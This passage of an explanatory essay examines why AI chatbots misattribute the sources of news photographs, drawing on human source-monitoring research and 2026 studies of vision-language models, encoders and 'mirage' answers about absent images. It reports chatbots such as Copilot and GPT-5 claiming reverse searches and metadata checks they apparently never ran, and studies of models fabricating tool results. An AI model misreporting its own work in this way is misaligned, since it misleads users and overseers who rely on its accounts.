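The person remembers the right source 40% of the time and guesses it correctly another 22% of the time, so they name the right source 62% of the time. They guess the wrong source another 22% of the time.

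A second person could get the same 62% with no memory for sources. If d is 0, a is 0.75 and the other values are unchanged, this person recognises 80 of the 100 items and guesses "A" for 60 of them, and two more correct guesses bring the total to 62. On items from source B, the first person still gets 62% right, but the second gets only 22%. Similarly, a chatbot that answered "Yemen" to every picture of famine would seem able to identify sources as long as all the pictures came from Yemen. A fair test of provenance therefore needs look-alikes from several places and a separate score for each place.

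Kinchla criticized the approach, and *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* (Batchelder, Riefer and Hu, 1994) then defended it as a good approximation.

The equation also helps to locate Grok's mistake. Al-Qattaa's photograph was a new item, so the correct response from memory was "new". In the equation, a new item can receive a source only through guessing, with a probability of bg for source A, or 10% with the values above. But a new item might also seem old because it resembles an old one, and the basic equation has no term for this. Someone who falsely recognises the Dawwas photograph as Hicks's could recall the source of Hicks's photograph perfectly and still give the wrong answer. This would look like a failure of source memory, although the error was in recognition.

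### Telling two similar videos apart

Huang, Liu and colleagues adapted several memory experiments for models that can watch video in *M³Eval* (June 2026). Their benchmark has 2,403 questions based on 451 videos, including films, television episodes and cooking tutorials. They paired videos with similar topics, scenes or storylines because psychologists have found that similar material interferes with memory most. They tested people and nine AI systems, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both of which now have successors.

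Huang and colleagues showed people and models two similar videos side by side, then asked them to choose which of four paragraphs described what had happened in one of the videos. Each of the three wrong paragraphs replaced one or two details with details from the other video, so every wrong choice attributed something to the wrong source. In one harder version, the videos swapped sides ten times. In another, the researchers cut each video into ten segments and alternated between the two videos in a single stream.

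A separate test played one video after the other and asked about a small visual detail in one of them, such as a colour or a marking. Of the four options, one was correct, two came from the other video, and one was unrelated to either. Choosing a detail from the other video is an intrusion, meaning an answer about one item that includes details from a similar item. Random guessing would produce intrusions 50% of the time. Huang and colleagues asked the same questions with the videos in both orders to see whether an earlier or a later video interfered more.

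| Test | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source identification, side by side | 89.6% | 62.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| Source identification, swapping sides | 81.3% | 37.5% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Source identification, alternating segments | 75.9% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 25% |
| Intrusions from an earlier video | 3.6% | 23.6% | 43.6% | 50% |
| Intrusions from a later video | 20.0% | 30.9% | 34.5% | 50% |

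People did far better than either model. GPT-5.4 scored barely above chance in the simplest version. The percentages fit a set of 48 questions, which would mean GPT-5.4 got 13 right, compared with an average of 12 for random guessing. Gemini would have got 30 right, but only 18 when the videos swapped sides.

A model could score low because it confused the two videos or because it missed what happened in them. Another test by Huang and colleagues helps separate these explanations. It used the same side-by-side format, but the wrong paragraphs contained plausible details that appeared in neither video. If models mix up similar videos, real details from the other video should mislead them more than invented ones. GPT-5.4 fit this prediction, scoring 27.1% with details from the other video and 47.1% with invented details. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, scoring 62.5% with details from the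 other video and 49.0% with invented details. Of the nine systems, five did worse with details from the other video and four did better. The two tests used different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these gaps.

The intrusion rates have a similar problem. Both models are below the 50% expected by chance, but largely because they answer correctly more often than guessing would. A better comparison uses only their wrong answers. Two of the three wrong options are intrusions, so random guessing would produce intrusions in two-thirds of errors. The published percentages fit 55 questions in each order. On that basis, GPT-5.4 made 64 errors over both orders, of which 43 (67%) were intrusions, and Gemini made 45, of which 30 (67%) were. For all nine systems together, 400 of 588 errors (68%) were intrusions.

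Most of the models' errors were intrusions, but random guessing would have produced almost the same proportion. The high intrusion rates are therefore weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle to resist interference from similar content. The people made only 17 errors, 13 of them intrusions, which is too few for a useful comparison.

A simpler explanation for the errors is that most models may have received too few frames to answer the questions. Gemini received one frame every two seconds, while GPT-5.4 and most of the others received 96 frames however long the video was. The source videos average about 54 minutes, so if Huang and colleagues joined two of them at full length, 96 frames would be less than one a minute. Many of the questions were about details that were visible only briefly, and GPT-5.4 may never have received the frame that contained the answer.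 The difference in sampling also makes it unsafe to conclude that Gemini remembers sources better.

Order also affected people and models differently. People had many more intrusions from a later video (20.0%) than from an earlier one (3.6%). The gap was smaller for Gemini and reversed for GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues suggest that new information tends to overwrite old memories in people, whereas a model can access every frame in its context equally well. They also found that playing either video twice, even the distracting one, improved the models' accuracy. Their explanation is that a model interprets each frame using only earlier ones, so a second showing lets it interpret the video with the whole of it already in context.

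In the test most relevant to provenance, Huang and colleagues asked about invented events that would have suited the two videos but appeared in neither. The possible answers were "Video 1", "Video 2", "Both videos" and "Neither video". People correctly chose "neither" 82.1% of the time. Gemini chose it 26.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 7.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. One open-weight model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 1.1%. The best of the nine, an agent system called VideoLucy, scored 40%.

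This resembles the Dawwas photograph case. Something new resembled known material, and the model assigned it to a known source instead of saying that it belonged to none. Ignorance alone can't explain a score of 7.4%, so GPT-5.4 must have had a strong tendency to name a source. But asking where an event happened implies that it did happen, and a model may simply accept that. In Batchelder and Riefer's terms, b could be very high, or the invented events could have seemed familiar because they resembled real ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same kind of question about events unrelated to either video.

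All the video pairs in the benchmark are similar, so the results can't show whether dissimilar videos would have caused fewer errors. That comparison was the main point of Lindsay and colleagues' experiment with people.

### Telling an image from its caption

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (April 2026) tested a simpler distinction in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*. They gave 11 open-weight models a photograph with a caption describing a different scene, and asked what was in either the image or the caption. One photograph might show a man playing a saxophone while the caption described a man walking through a market. A model that distinguished the two sources would mention the saxophone only when asked about the image.

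Hua and colleagues measured success by selectivity. They counted the answers that came from the requested input, subtracted those that came from the other one, and divided by the total of both. A model that answered from the right input 90 times and from the wrong one 10 times has a selectivity of 0.8. A score of 1 means the model always used the right input, 0 means it used both equally often, and −1 means it always used the wrong one. Another AI model judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 88 of 100.

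Ten of the 11 models had a positive score; the exception, InstructBLIP-7B, used the wrong input more often than the right one. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B had nearly perfect scores, while many smaller models were unreliable. So a capable model can usually report which of two very different inputs contained a piece of information.

Models could do this in two ways. They could rely on labels, since many receive special markers at the start and end of an image, and in this experiment the word "Caption" came before the text. Or they could recognise an image by its content, as people recognise a radio story by its lack of pictures. To find out which they did, Hua and colleagues swapped the labels of the image and the caption for three of the best models. A model that relied only on labels would then name the wrong input every time, while one that relied only on content would be unaffected.

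The result was in between. Selectivity fell but stayed well above zero, so content counted for more than labels when the two conflicted. But this average combines very different results for questions about the image and questions about the caption. The models still described the image correctly when asked about it. When asked about the caption, they did no better than chance, and InternVL3-14B did worse than chance.

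Hua and colleagues think this is because nothing about a sentence identifies it as a caption, whereas an image is recognisable as an image whatever its label. To test this, they changed the word for the written input. Swapping the markers made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL-32B when the input was called "text", but a large difference when it was called a "document". The model seems to have relied on content when it was distinctive and on labels otherwise.

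One of their examples resembles a small look-alike error. The photograph showed a building with the slogan "pain is temporary, quitting lasts forever" on its front, and the caption was about a woman cooking. When asked what the caption said, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave the slogan. Words in a photograph look a lot like a caption, and the model attributed them to the wrong input. This is one answer from a model that was usually right, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

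In another experiment, Hua and colleagues let models process the image and caption with the markers in place, then removed the markers but kept the internal representations the models had already formed of both. For two of the three models, selectivity on caption questions recovered from near zero to around 0.6. Some of the information in the markers had evidently spread into the representation of the caption. A model can thus attach something like a source label to the contents of its context, whereas human memories, as Johnson and colleagues describe them, carry no such labels.

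These labels can be manipulated. Hua and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-32B answer from the wrong input almost every time by adding specially trained vectors to the markers' representations. The intervention requires access to the model's internals and made the answers less fluent, so it doesn't reflect ordinary use.

Hua and colleagues chose captions that were very unlike the photographs, so we can learn little from their main test about the effect of similarity. Telling a caption from a photograph is also about the easiest source distinction a model could face. A simple classifier can separate the image embeddings from the text embeddings with 99.9% accuracy before the language model has processed anything. Photographs by al-Qattaa and Hicks both reach the model as images, so no comparable difference separates them.

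### Inputs in the context and images in training

Both studies concern inputs in the model's context. If Grok's error came from Hicks's portrait, Grok confused a picture in its context with something learned in training, unless a search had retrieved the portrait. Hua and colleagues draw this distinction and say that they study how models track sources in the context, not what models acquire in training.

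A model could be good at distinguishing sources in its context and bad at distinguishing sources in its training data, or the reverse. In the context, each input has its own position and often its own marker, and the model can attend to the input again while it writes its answer. In training, a picture only causes small adjustments to weights that millions of other pictures also adjust. So Gemma-3-12B's near-perfect selectivity and GPT-5.4's poor results with videos don't establish whether either model can tell which of its training images a new photograph resembles. The tests apply more directly when a chatbot searches for a photograph and retrieves pages about a similar one, since both pictures may then be in the context.

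People and models also differ in what they have to remember. A person who sees Hicks's photograph in a newspaper experiences an event at a particular time and place, and the newspaper is part of that event, even if they later forget it. A model may process the same photograph hundreds of times, with different captions, on pages that credit different outlets or nobody. Cash and colleagues' students made the most errors with faces that had appeared in several places, and a photograph with many captions might have a similarly weak link to its source. That is speculation, though, because the students saw each face at most three times, in a single session.

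The training data may also have contained no caption or article linking the photograph to Hicks. A model could then recognise the photograph but only guess who took it. In Batchelder and Riefer's terms, D would be high and d would be zero.

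## Can a model tell what it saw from what it made up?

When a model recognises a photograph but guesses who took it, its answer combines a picture from the user with a name from the model. People do something similar when they remember an event they partly saw and partly imagined. In 2026 several research groups tested whether models can do reality monitoring, which means distinguishing information they were given from information they generated. The tests used objects, single words and missing pictures, so they measure something related to provenance misattribution, not the error itself. The closest evidence about provenance is a few answers in the Tow Center's test, in which chatbots described checks they had apparently never made.

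### How people tell perception from imagination

In the standard account, which Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981, people judge whether they perceived or imagined something from what the memory contains, as they do when judging other sources. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) uses the example of watching a film. Someone who has watched one will probably remember where and when they saw it, and will have a vivid impression of some scenes. A memory of pure fantasy tends to contain more about the mental work that produced it.

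Mistakes are therefore more likely when something imagined is very vivid, or when it came to mind so easily that it left little trace of mental work. The vividness can come from a different memory. When Henkel and Franklin's participants claimed to have seen imagined objects that looked like real ones, they seem to have borrowed details from their memories of the real ones.

Finke and colleagues tested whether the ease of imagining a shape affects people's memory of whether they saw it. They showed people halves of symmetrical shapes and asked them to imagine the rest. People found this easier when the missing half was on the left or right than when it was at the top or bottom (1.86 against 2.50 on a five-point scale of difficulty). Another group later had to say which shapes they had seen whole. Those who had imagined the easy completions did worse than people who had seen the same halves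 without imagining anything. Imagining the harder completions caused no such problem, presumably because people remembered the effort.

Finke and colleagues also expected that events partly perceived and partly imagined would be especially easy to mistake for wholly perceived ones. A model's answer about a photograph is this kind of mixture, since it starts from a real picture and adds a name or place that the picture may not show.

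People also tend to err in one direction. In *Monitoring what is real*, 45 people studied familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", and had to supply the second word of some pairs. They were more likely to mistake a word they had supplied for one they had perceived than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember making something up, so when they don't, they assume they perceived it.

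### Adding a thought to a model

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested reality monitoring in models by putting a "thought" there themselves. They worked with activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers. To find the numbers that stand for a dog, for instance, they recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about dog" and subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words. They then added the result to the model's activations during a different task:

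h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here h is the activation at one token, ‖h‖ is its length, v is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original.

The instructions told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and that this thought would be separate from the image. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether a thought had been injected, and name the thought. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model reported an injection, named the right concept and did not also list it as something it saw. In the main test, they added the concept only while the model was writing its answer, so it was never in the picture or the question.

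Google's Gemma-3-27B did best of the six open-weight models. With a plain grey picture, it met all three conditions in 34.7% of 150 trials. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials that had none. The injection could simply have pushed the word into the answer, so the researchers also asked the model for the first word that came to mind. It gave the exact concept 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they asked about thoughts. Gemma therefore had some access to the added concept as a thought. Four of the other models fell below their own baselines on this comparison, and the fifth didn't follow the instructions for it.

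When the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% (52 trials) to 2.7% (four trials). It usually named the visible object correctly but stopped reporting the thought. The same happened with real photographs of everyday objects, where the rate fell from 41.7% to 1.9%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for questions about a photograph's source, because such a photograph always shows something.

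Stronger injections made Gemma more likely to report the concept as something it saw. With the grey picture, it did so in 0% of trials at α = 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4, although the strongest injections sometimes broke the format of its answers. This fits Johnson and Raye's idea that people mistake vivid imaginings for perceptions. If a picture of a starving child strongly activates "Yemen" inside a model, the model may treat Yemen as part of what the picture shows. But the experiment injected only concepts of ordinary objects, and a picture doesn't show a country in the way it shows a dog.

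Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Without the statement that thoughts were separate from the image, Gemma's success rate fell to 10%, and it reported the concept as visible in 65% of trials instead of 23%. When the question about thoughts came before the question about the picture, the success rate was zero. Under one rewording, Gemma made the opposite mistake and reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures with no injection, such as "temptation" for an apple.

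Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then asked for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts. For each photograph, they chose an object that wasn't in it. Without an injection, no caption mentioned that object. When they added the object to the activations for the picture itself, 87% of captions mentioned it, including one that described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

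The 87% isn't clear evidence of a failure of reality monitoring, because the researchers had changed the numbers that represent the picture to include pizza, so reporting pizza was a reasonable reading of the evidence. In a better test, they left those numbers alone and added the concept only while the model wrote. The absent object then appeared in 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4.

Injections affected answers to direct questions much less. Gemma answered yes to "Is there a … in the image?" for 7% of absent objects without an injection and 12% to 19% with one, and adding an unrelated concept had a similar effect. So a model can include an object in a caption even if it would usually answer no when asked directly whether the object is there. It is unknown whether the same is true of sources, but this would be easy to test by comparing answers to "Where is this from?" and "Is there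 anything in this picture that shows it is from Yemen?"

These results all depend on an artificial intervention. They show that a concept active inside a model can end up in its description of a picture, but not how often this happens without the intervention.

### Words the model was given and words it produced

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, ran a text-only test closer to the human experiments. They gave six open-weight models either a complete word pair to copy or a first word to complete, then asked whether the second word had come from outside or from the model. When asked immediately, the models recognised all of their own words. Accuracy on supplied words varied, and one small model identified only 47.9% of them correctly in one version of the test. Many of those errors started with a model failing to copy the word it was given.

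In another experiment, the models worked through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. They correctly identified the source of 66.42% of supplied words and 47.57% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. Without corrective feedback, the gap was wider, at 76.34% and 38.46%.

The models attributed supplied words more accurately than their own, but much of that gap looks like a habit of answering "supplied". Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. Most could barely tell the two apart, though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did much better. Like people, the models more often credited their own words to someone else than the reverse. Ranjan and colleagues suggest instead that supplied words were easier to attribute because they carried more perceptual and contextual detail.

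Asking a model how sure it is would not have exposed these errors. After the delay, the models' confidence on a six-point scale differed by an average of only 0.001 points between right and wrong answers. In the immediate test, confidence had been higher when the answer was right.

### Describing pictures that were never there

A mirage, in the narrowest sense, is a confident description of a picture that nobody supplied. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Phantom-0 to measure how often models produce one. It has 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", with no pictures attached. GPT-5 graded the responses, counting as a mirage any answer that neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty.

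All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. A standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% of questions for most models. These models have since been replaced, and the paper reports that mirages were less common in the companies' own chatbot interfaces than through an API. But similar rates returned when a line in the prompt said there was one attachment.

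One of the answers looks much like a provenance error. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro which art movement a painting belonged to, without supplying an image, it attributed the painting to Giotto di Bondone. It named the fresco as *The Entry into Jerusalem*, dated it to about 1305, and described the shading on the robes. The artist, title and date match a real fresco, but visual similarity can't explain the answer because there was no image.

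This weakens one clue in the Dawwas case. The child, country and month in Grok's answer were also real and belonged together, but that doesn't show that Grok matched the picture to a particular photograph. The picture probably contributed at least the idea of a famine, since just asking where a photograph comes from doesn't suggest one.

Mirages might also explain some of the errors in Full Fact's trial, such as ChatGPT's "East Lancs car boot sale", because the models received links instead of image files. Mirages can occur when there is a picture, too. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) tested 14 models on about 19,000 examples, some with blank or unrelated pictures, and found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. Training can lower such rates considerably, according to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026).

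### How much accuracy survives without the picture

Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six established benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with pictures. The figure is the ratio

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

The ratio does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, where random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scored 70% with the scans would keep 71% of its accuracy without them by guessing at random.

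Models also differed more than the averages suggest. Asadi and colleagues give the number of correct answers without images for three of the benchmarks. By those counts, GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% of its accuracy without images, while Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, kept 47% to 55%. On two of the three benchmarks, images added more to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy than it achieved without them, although the paper reports that this didn't happen for any model on any benchmark.

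GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the picture was missing and asked for its best guess. Across 30 subjects in one benchmark, it scored higher without this notice in 23, lower in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if a picture were there, but not when it has been told to guess.

That is possible, but asking for a "best guess" may instead lead a model to reason less about the problem. The comparison used only one wording and one model. Telling the model that the picture was missing, while still asking for the same careful reasoning as before, would help separate these explanations.

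### Signs of a mirage inside the model

If models can answer without a picture, they may sometimes ignore one that is there. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers asked each question with and without its picture. They labelled the answer given with the picture as mirage-like if it agreed with the other answer and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model said it needed a picture when it had none.

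To reduce the influence of the question's wording, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed even though the picture and the meaning stayed the same. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activations while it had the picture. As a check, they trained another classifier on the words of the answer. The following table gives the accuracy of both kinds of classifier. Guessing would give 50% for the probes.

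| Benchmark | Ovis, activations | Ovis, words | Qwen, activations | Qwen, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (medical scans) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The activations contained some information that the words did not, most clearly for the medical scans, but elsewhere the advantage was often small. The labels are also rough, because a model could use a scan properly and still give the same answer it would have given without it, particularly to a yes-or-no question.

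Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, reached 97.4%. This figure may be partly circular, because the labels themselves depended on what the model wrote without the picture. If it wrote "I cannot see an image", the activations would very likely reflect that, and the probe would only have to detect a refusal.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a mirage can arise in two ways. A model may form a "spurious image", an internal representation of visual details that aren't in the picture. Or it may rely on "textual biases" and go straight from the wording of the question to a likely answer. In the case of the Dawwas photograph, a spurious image might include the hospital bed from Hicks's portrait. A model relying on textual biases could answer without representing the bed if the question mentioned a starving child.

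The main support for this division is that the probes worked best on medical scans, where almost none of the questions can be answered from the text alone. Accuracy on the other benchmarks did not improve when the researchers trained probes on only the questions that seemed to need a picture, as it might have if a mix of different kinds of mirage had made the probes' task harder. The researchers describe the division as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. Testing it would require changing the supposed spurious image inside a model and seeing whether the answer changed too.

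### Invented checks

In the Tow Center's test, Copilot attributed a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake to a "John Smith" in Moscow. It claimed to have used the metadata, the three reverse image searches, Bellingcat's Shadow Finder, which works out possible locations from shadows, and the US Copyright Office's public records. Nothing in the answer shows an intention to deceive, though Columbia Journalism Review calls answers like this lies.

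Copilot named the wrong source and falsely reported how it found it. Either error can occur without the other. Google's summary of the Goa beach video gave the wrong place, but the search behind it was apparently real. In some of Asadi and colleagues' benchmark tests, models reached the right answer but supported it with visual details from a picture they never received. A reader can check the source in a photo agency's archive, but needs a record of the searches to tell whether the model ran them.

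GPT-5 called a real photograph from Gaza AI-generated, citing a "thorough reverse search". This claim is harder to classify. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run reverse image searches in the same test, because it gave correct addresses of pages containing the picture it was given. It may have run one here that missed the photograph. It may have searched for a written description of the scene, as the other chatbots generally did, and called that a reverse search. Or it may have run no search. Even a real search with no match would have been weak evidence that the picture was fake.

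Models can invent a check when they write an answer before the tool they requested has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models had given wrong answers, and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of those runs, depending on the model. In 469 of the runs by proprietary models, no tool had run. In 462 of these, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in a single piece of text. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the "result" was only the model's prediction of what the tool would return.

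The software was partly at fault there. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this setup and 93.5% with another. Copilot may work differently, so this is only a possible explanation for its report.

Models can also make things up when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which every tool call failed to supply the necessary information. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a made-up reason for declining. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned an empty, corrupted or otherwise unusable value. An image search that finds nothing but reports no error would put a model in a similar position, although the tasks used internal company-style systems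 rather than image searches.

An invented result can also cause errors in later answers. If a chatbot writes that Google Lens found a match, that sentence stays in the conversation, and the chatbot may later treat it as something the search returned. The models in Ranjan and colleagues' study made this kind of error with single words when they attributed their own output to an outside source.

### What stated reasoning can show

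Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before or alongside their answers. For a photograph, this might list a number plate, a style of building and a search. It is tempting to read the list as a record of how the model reached the source. But a description of a picture is evidence that the model used the picture only if the model would be less likely to write it otherwise. In terms of odds:

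odds after reading = odds before reading × P(description | picture used) ÷ P(description | picture not used)

Suppose a model uses the picture in 70% of its answers, and writes a detailed visual description 90% of the time whether or not it used the picture. Because the description is equally likely either way, the chance that the model used the picture is still 70% after someone reads it. If the model wrote such descriptions in only 10% of the answers where it didn't use the picture, the chance would rise to about 95%.

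Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the reasoning that models wrote with and without pictures, which suggests a fraction close to 1. However, they seem to have judged this by reading the outputs, and they didn't report how often a reader could tell the two apart. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. It beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A model can therefore write a convincing visual explanation without seeing the X-ray.

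Specific details are better evidence than general ones that a model used the picture. When Perplexity analysed the photograph of the Valencia floods, it mentioned the blue European Union band on a car's number plate. A model without the picture would be unlikely to mention that, so Perplexity's answer almost certainly drew on the picture. But it is unclear whether the number plate led Perplexity to Valencia. It could have recognised the floods from the muddy water, or from a similar news photograph, and listed the number plate afterwards because it fit the answer.

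The same problem applies to look-alikes. A model that matched the Dawwas photograph to Hicks's portrait could explain its answer by pointing to the girl's thin arms, and so could a model that guessed Yemen because it associates famine with Yemen. Both explanations would be true of the picture. Asking the model again without the picture can show that the picture made a difference, if the answer changes by more than random variation would explain. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the picture the first time, or it may have used the picture and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway.

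## How does one picture call up facts about another?

If Grok didn't search for the Dawwas photograph, its mistake could have happened in five steps. The encoder kept the picture's broad content but lost some of the detail. What remained resembled Hicks's portrait. The language model then identified the girl as Amal Hussain, recalled facts connected with her, and stated them in a fluent reply.

Researchers have evidence for parts of this sequence, but from different models doing different tasks. No one appears to have traced all five steps in a model naming the source of a photograph.

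| Step | What experiments have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses detail | Common encoders give almost the same embedding to some pictures that people easily tell apart | That they lose the details that would separate two news photographs |
| The result resembles a better-known picture | Different scenes can have nearly identical embeddings | That the closest match is often a famous picture |
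| The language model settles on an identity | Replacing the internal data for one celebrity's picture with another's changes the name the model gives | That a look-alike can have the same effect |
| The model recalls facts about that identity | Models recall facts about subjects they have recognised in pictures | That they do the same for subjects they have misidentified |
| The answer states the facts fluently | Models give detailed answers even when there is no picture | Very little |

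### Details that the encoder loses

Many open-weight models use CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained by the contrastive method described earlier. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search through two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP represents as almost identical but another encoder can tell apart. The pairs had a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures without captions.

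The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs", such as whether a dog was facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models earned credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored above 25%, but the other models scored below it. Models that can't tell two pictures apart can score below chance because they tend to give the same answer for both, and one of the two will be wrong.

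Those models are long out of date, but a related test has been run on newer encoders. The encoder must match two pictures to their descriptions, and a pair counts only if both matches are correct. The test has 15 pairs in each of nine categories, such as colour, viewpoint and text. OpenAI's CLIP scored about 20%. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of between 37% and 38% for Google's SigLIP and 35.6% for its successor, SigLIP2.

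The newer encoders are better, but this comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The researchers built the test from pictures that one version of CLIP confused, so CLIP was bound to do badly. A search for pictures that SigLIP2 confuses would find a different set. Because of this selection, the scores also don't measure how often an encoder confuses ordinary photographs.

Extra training helps older encoders more than newer ones. Wang and colleagues trained encoders on long captions and before-and-after pairs of slightly edited pictures. CLIP's score rose from 18.5% to 30.4%, but SigLIP2's rose only from 35.6% to 36.3%. *un²CLIP* (2025) also reports gains from retraining CLIP to capture more visual detail.

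Text matters most for provenance, because a street sign or an agency credit can settle where a picture comes from. SigLIP2 matched only one of the 15 pairs in the text category, even at its higher resolution. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports more encouraging results from a larger comparison, in which SigLIP2 encoders took the top six places. With the same language model and pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, CLIP scored 32.56 on questions about text in pictures, and a SigLIP2 encoder scored 37.55. A similar SigLIP2 encoder that received 512 by 512 pixels scored 47.79, so the extra pixels helped more than the change of encoder. A model may therefore miss a sign in a small copy of a photograph but read it in a larger one.

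Some newer models have no separate encoder. They learn an implicit one, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), so they may well lose detail too.

Even recent encoders trained without captions can place different scenes close together. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Two photographs, captioned "A vibrant UK city with red double decker buses riding along the street" and "An old city building with a spire at night", have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a cosine similarity of only 0.44. In about 2% of the pairs the researchers compared, the image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4.

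Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove this mismatch, because pictures and captions contain different information. That fits provenance well, since a caption may include "UK" when nothing in the picture indicates it. But the low caption similarity doesn't prove that the encoder lost anything, because the caption writers may have mentioned different things about two pictures that really do look alike.

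### Settling on a name

A model can also fail to use details that its encoder preserves. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models compare pictures directly or turn them into words first. They marked a point on an object in one picture and asked models which of four points in a second picture matched it. Some points had common names, such as the pedal of a bicycle, while others had none, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame.

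Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, matched 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones when it could reason in words first. When the researchers skipped the written answer and chose the point with the most similar internal representation, the scores rose to 68.6% and 61.6%. The model's internal representations held most of the information needed to match the unnamed points, but its written answers used much less of it.

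The gap was wider for simple shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B matched nearly all the familiar ones, such as stars and circles, but at best 57.1% of random squiggles, even though its internal representations were good enough to match 86.1%. Reasoning in words made it worse at squiggles, apparently because it invented descriptions of them. Shahgir and colleagues taught models arbitrary names for new shapes, which improved performance. They also decoded the models' activations into words at successive layers. For a star, the words progressed from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star".

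Faces are closer to the Dawwas case, but the evidence on them is weaker. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 85.2% of celebrities' faces across pictures and 65.7% of invented people's. But its internal representations also separated the celebrities better, by 92.8% to 74.1%. Its written answers fell short of its representations by about eight points for both groups, so having a name for a face seems to have made little difference to how well this model used its representations. In smaller models of the same family, the shortfall was clearly larger for unknown faces.

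A model that relies on names to identify pictures would have no name for a girl who first appeared in the news last week. It might then give her the name from the most similar picture. This is a plausible extension of these results, but the experiments did not test it. When the models had no name for the squiggles, they made up descriptions, which is a different mistake from giving one shape another's name.

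*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. The researchers showed the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture of a well-known subject, such as a celebrity or a landmark, and asked for its name, but replaced the model's activations for that picture with activations from a picture of another subject. The model usually named the second subject when they made the swap in the first half of its layers, but named the first when they made it after about layer 20, because information about the subject's identity had already moved from the activations for the picture to those for the words.

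In this experiment, the researchers completely replaced the model's activations for one picture with those for another, and the model named the subject of the second picture. That answer was correct for the activations it then had. A look-alike, however, produces activations that are only similar, and how similar they must be before the model gives the wrong name has not been measured. Researchers could test this by blending the activations for two pictures in different proportions and recording when the name changes.

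### Recalling the facts

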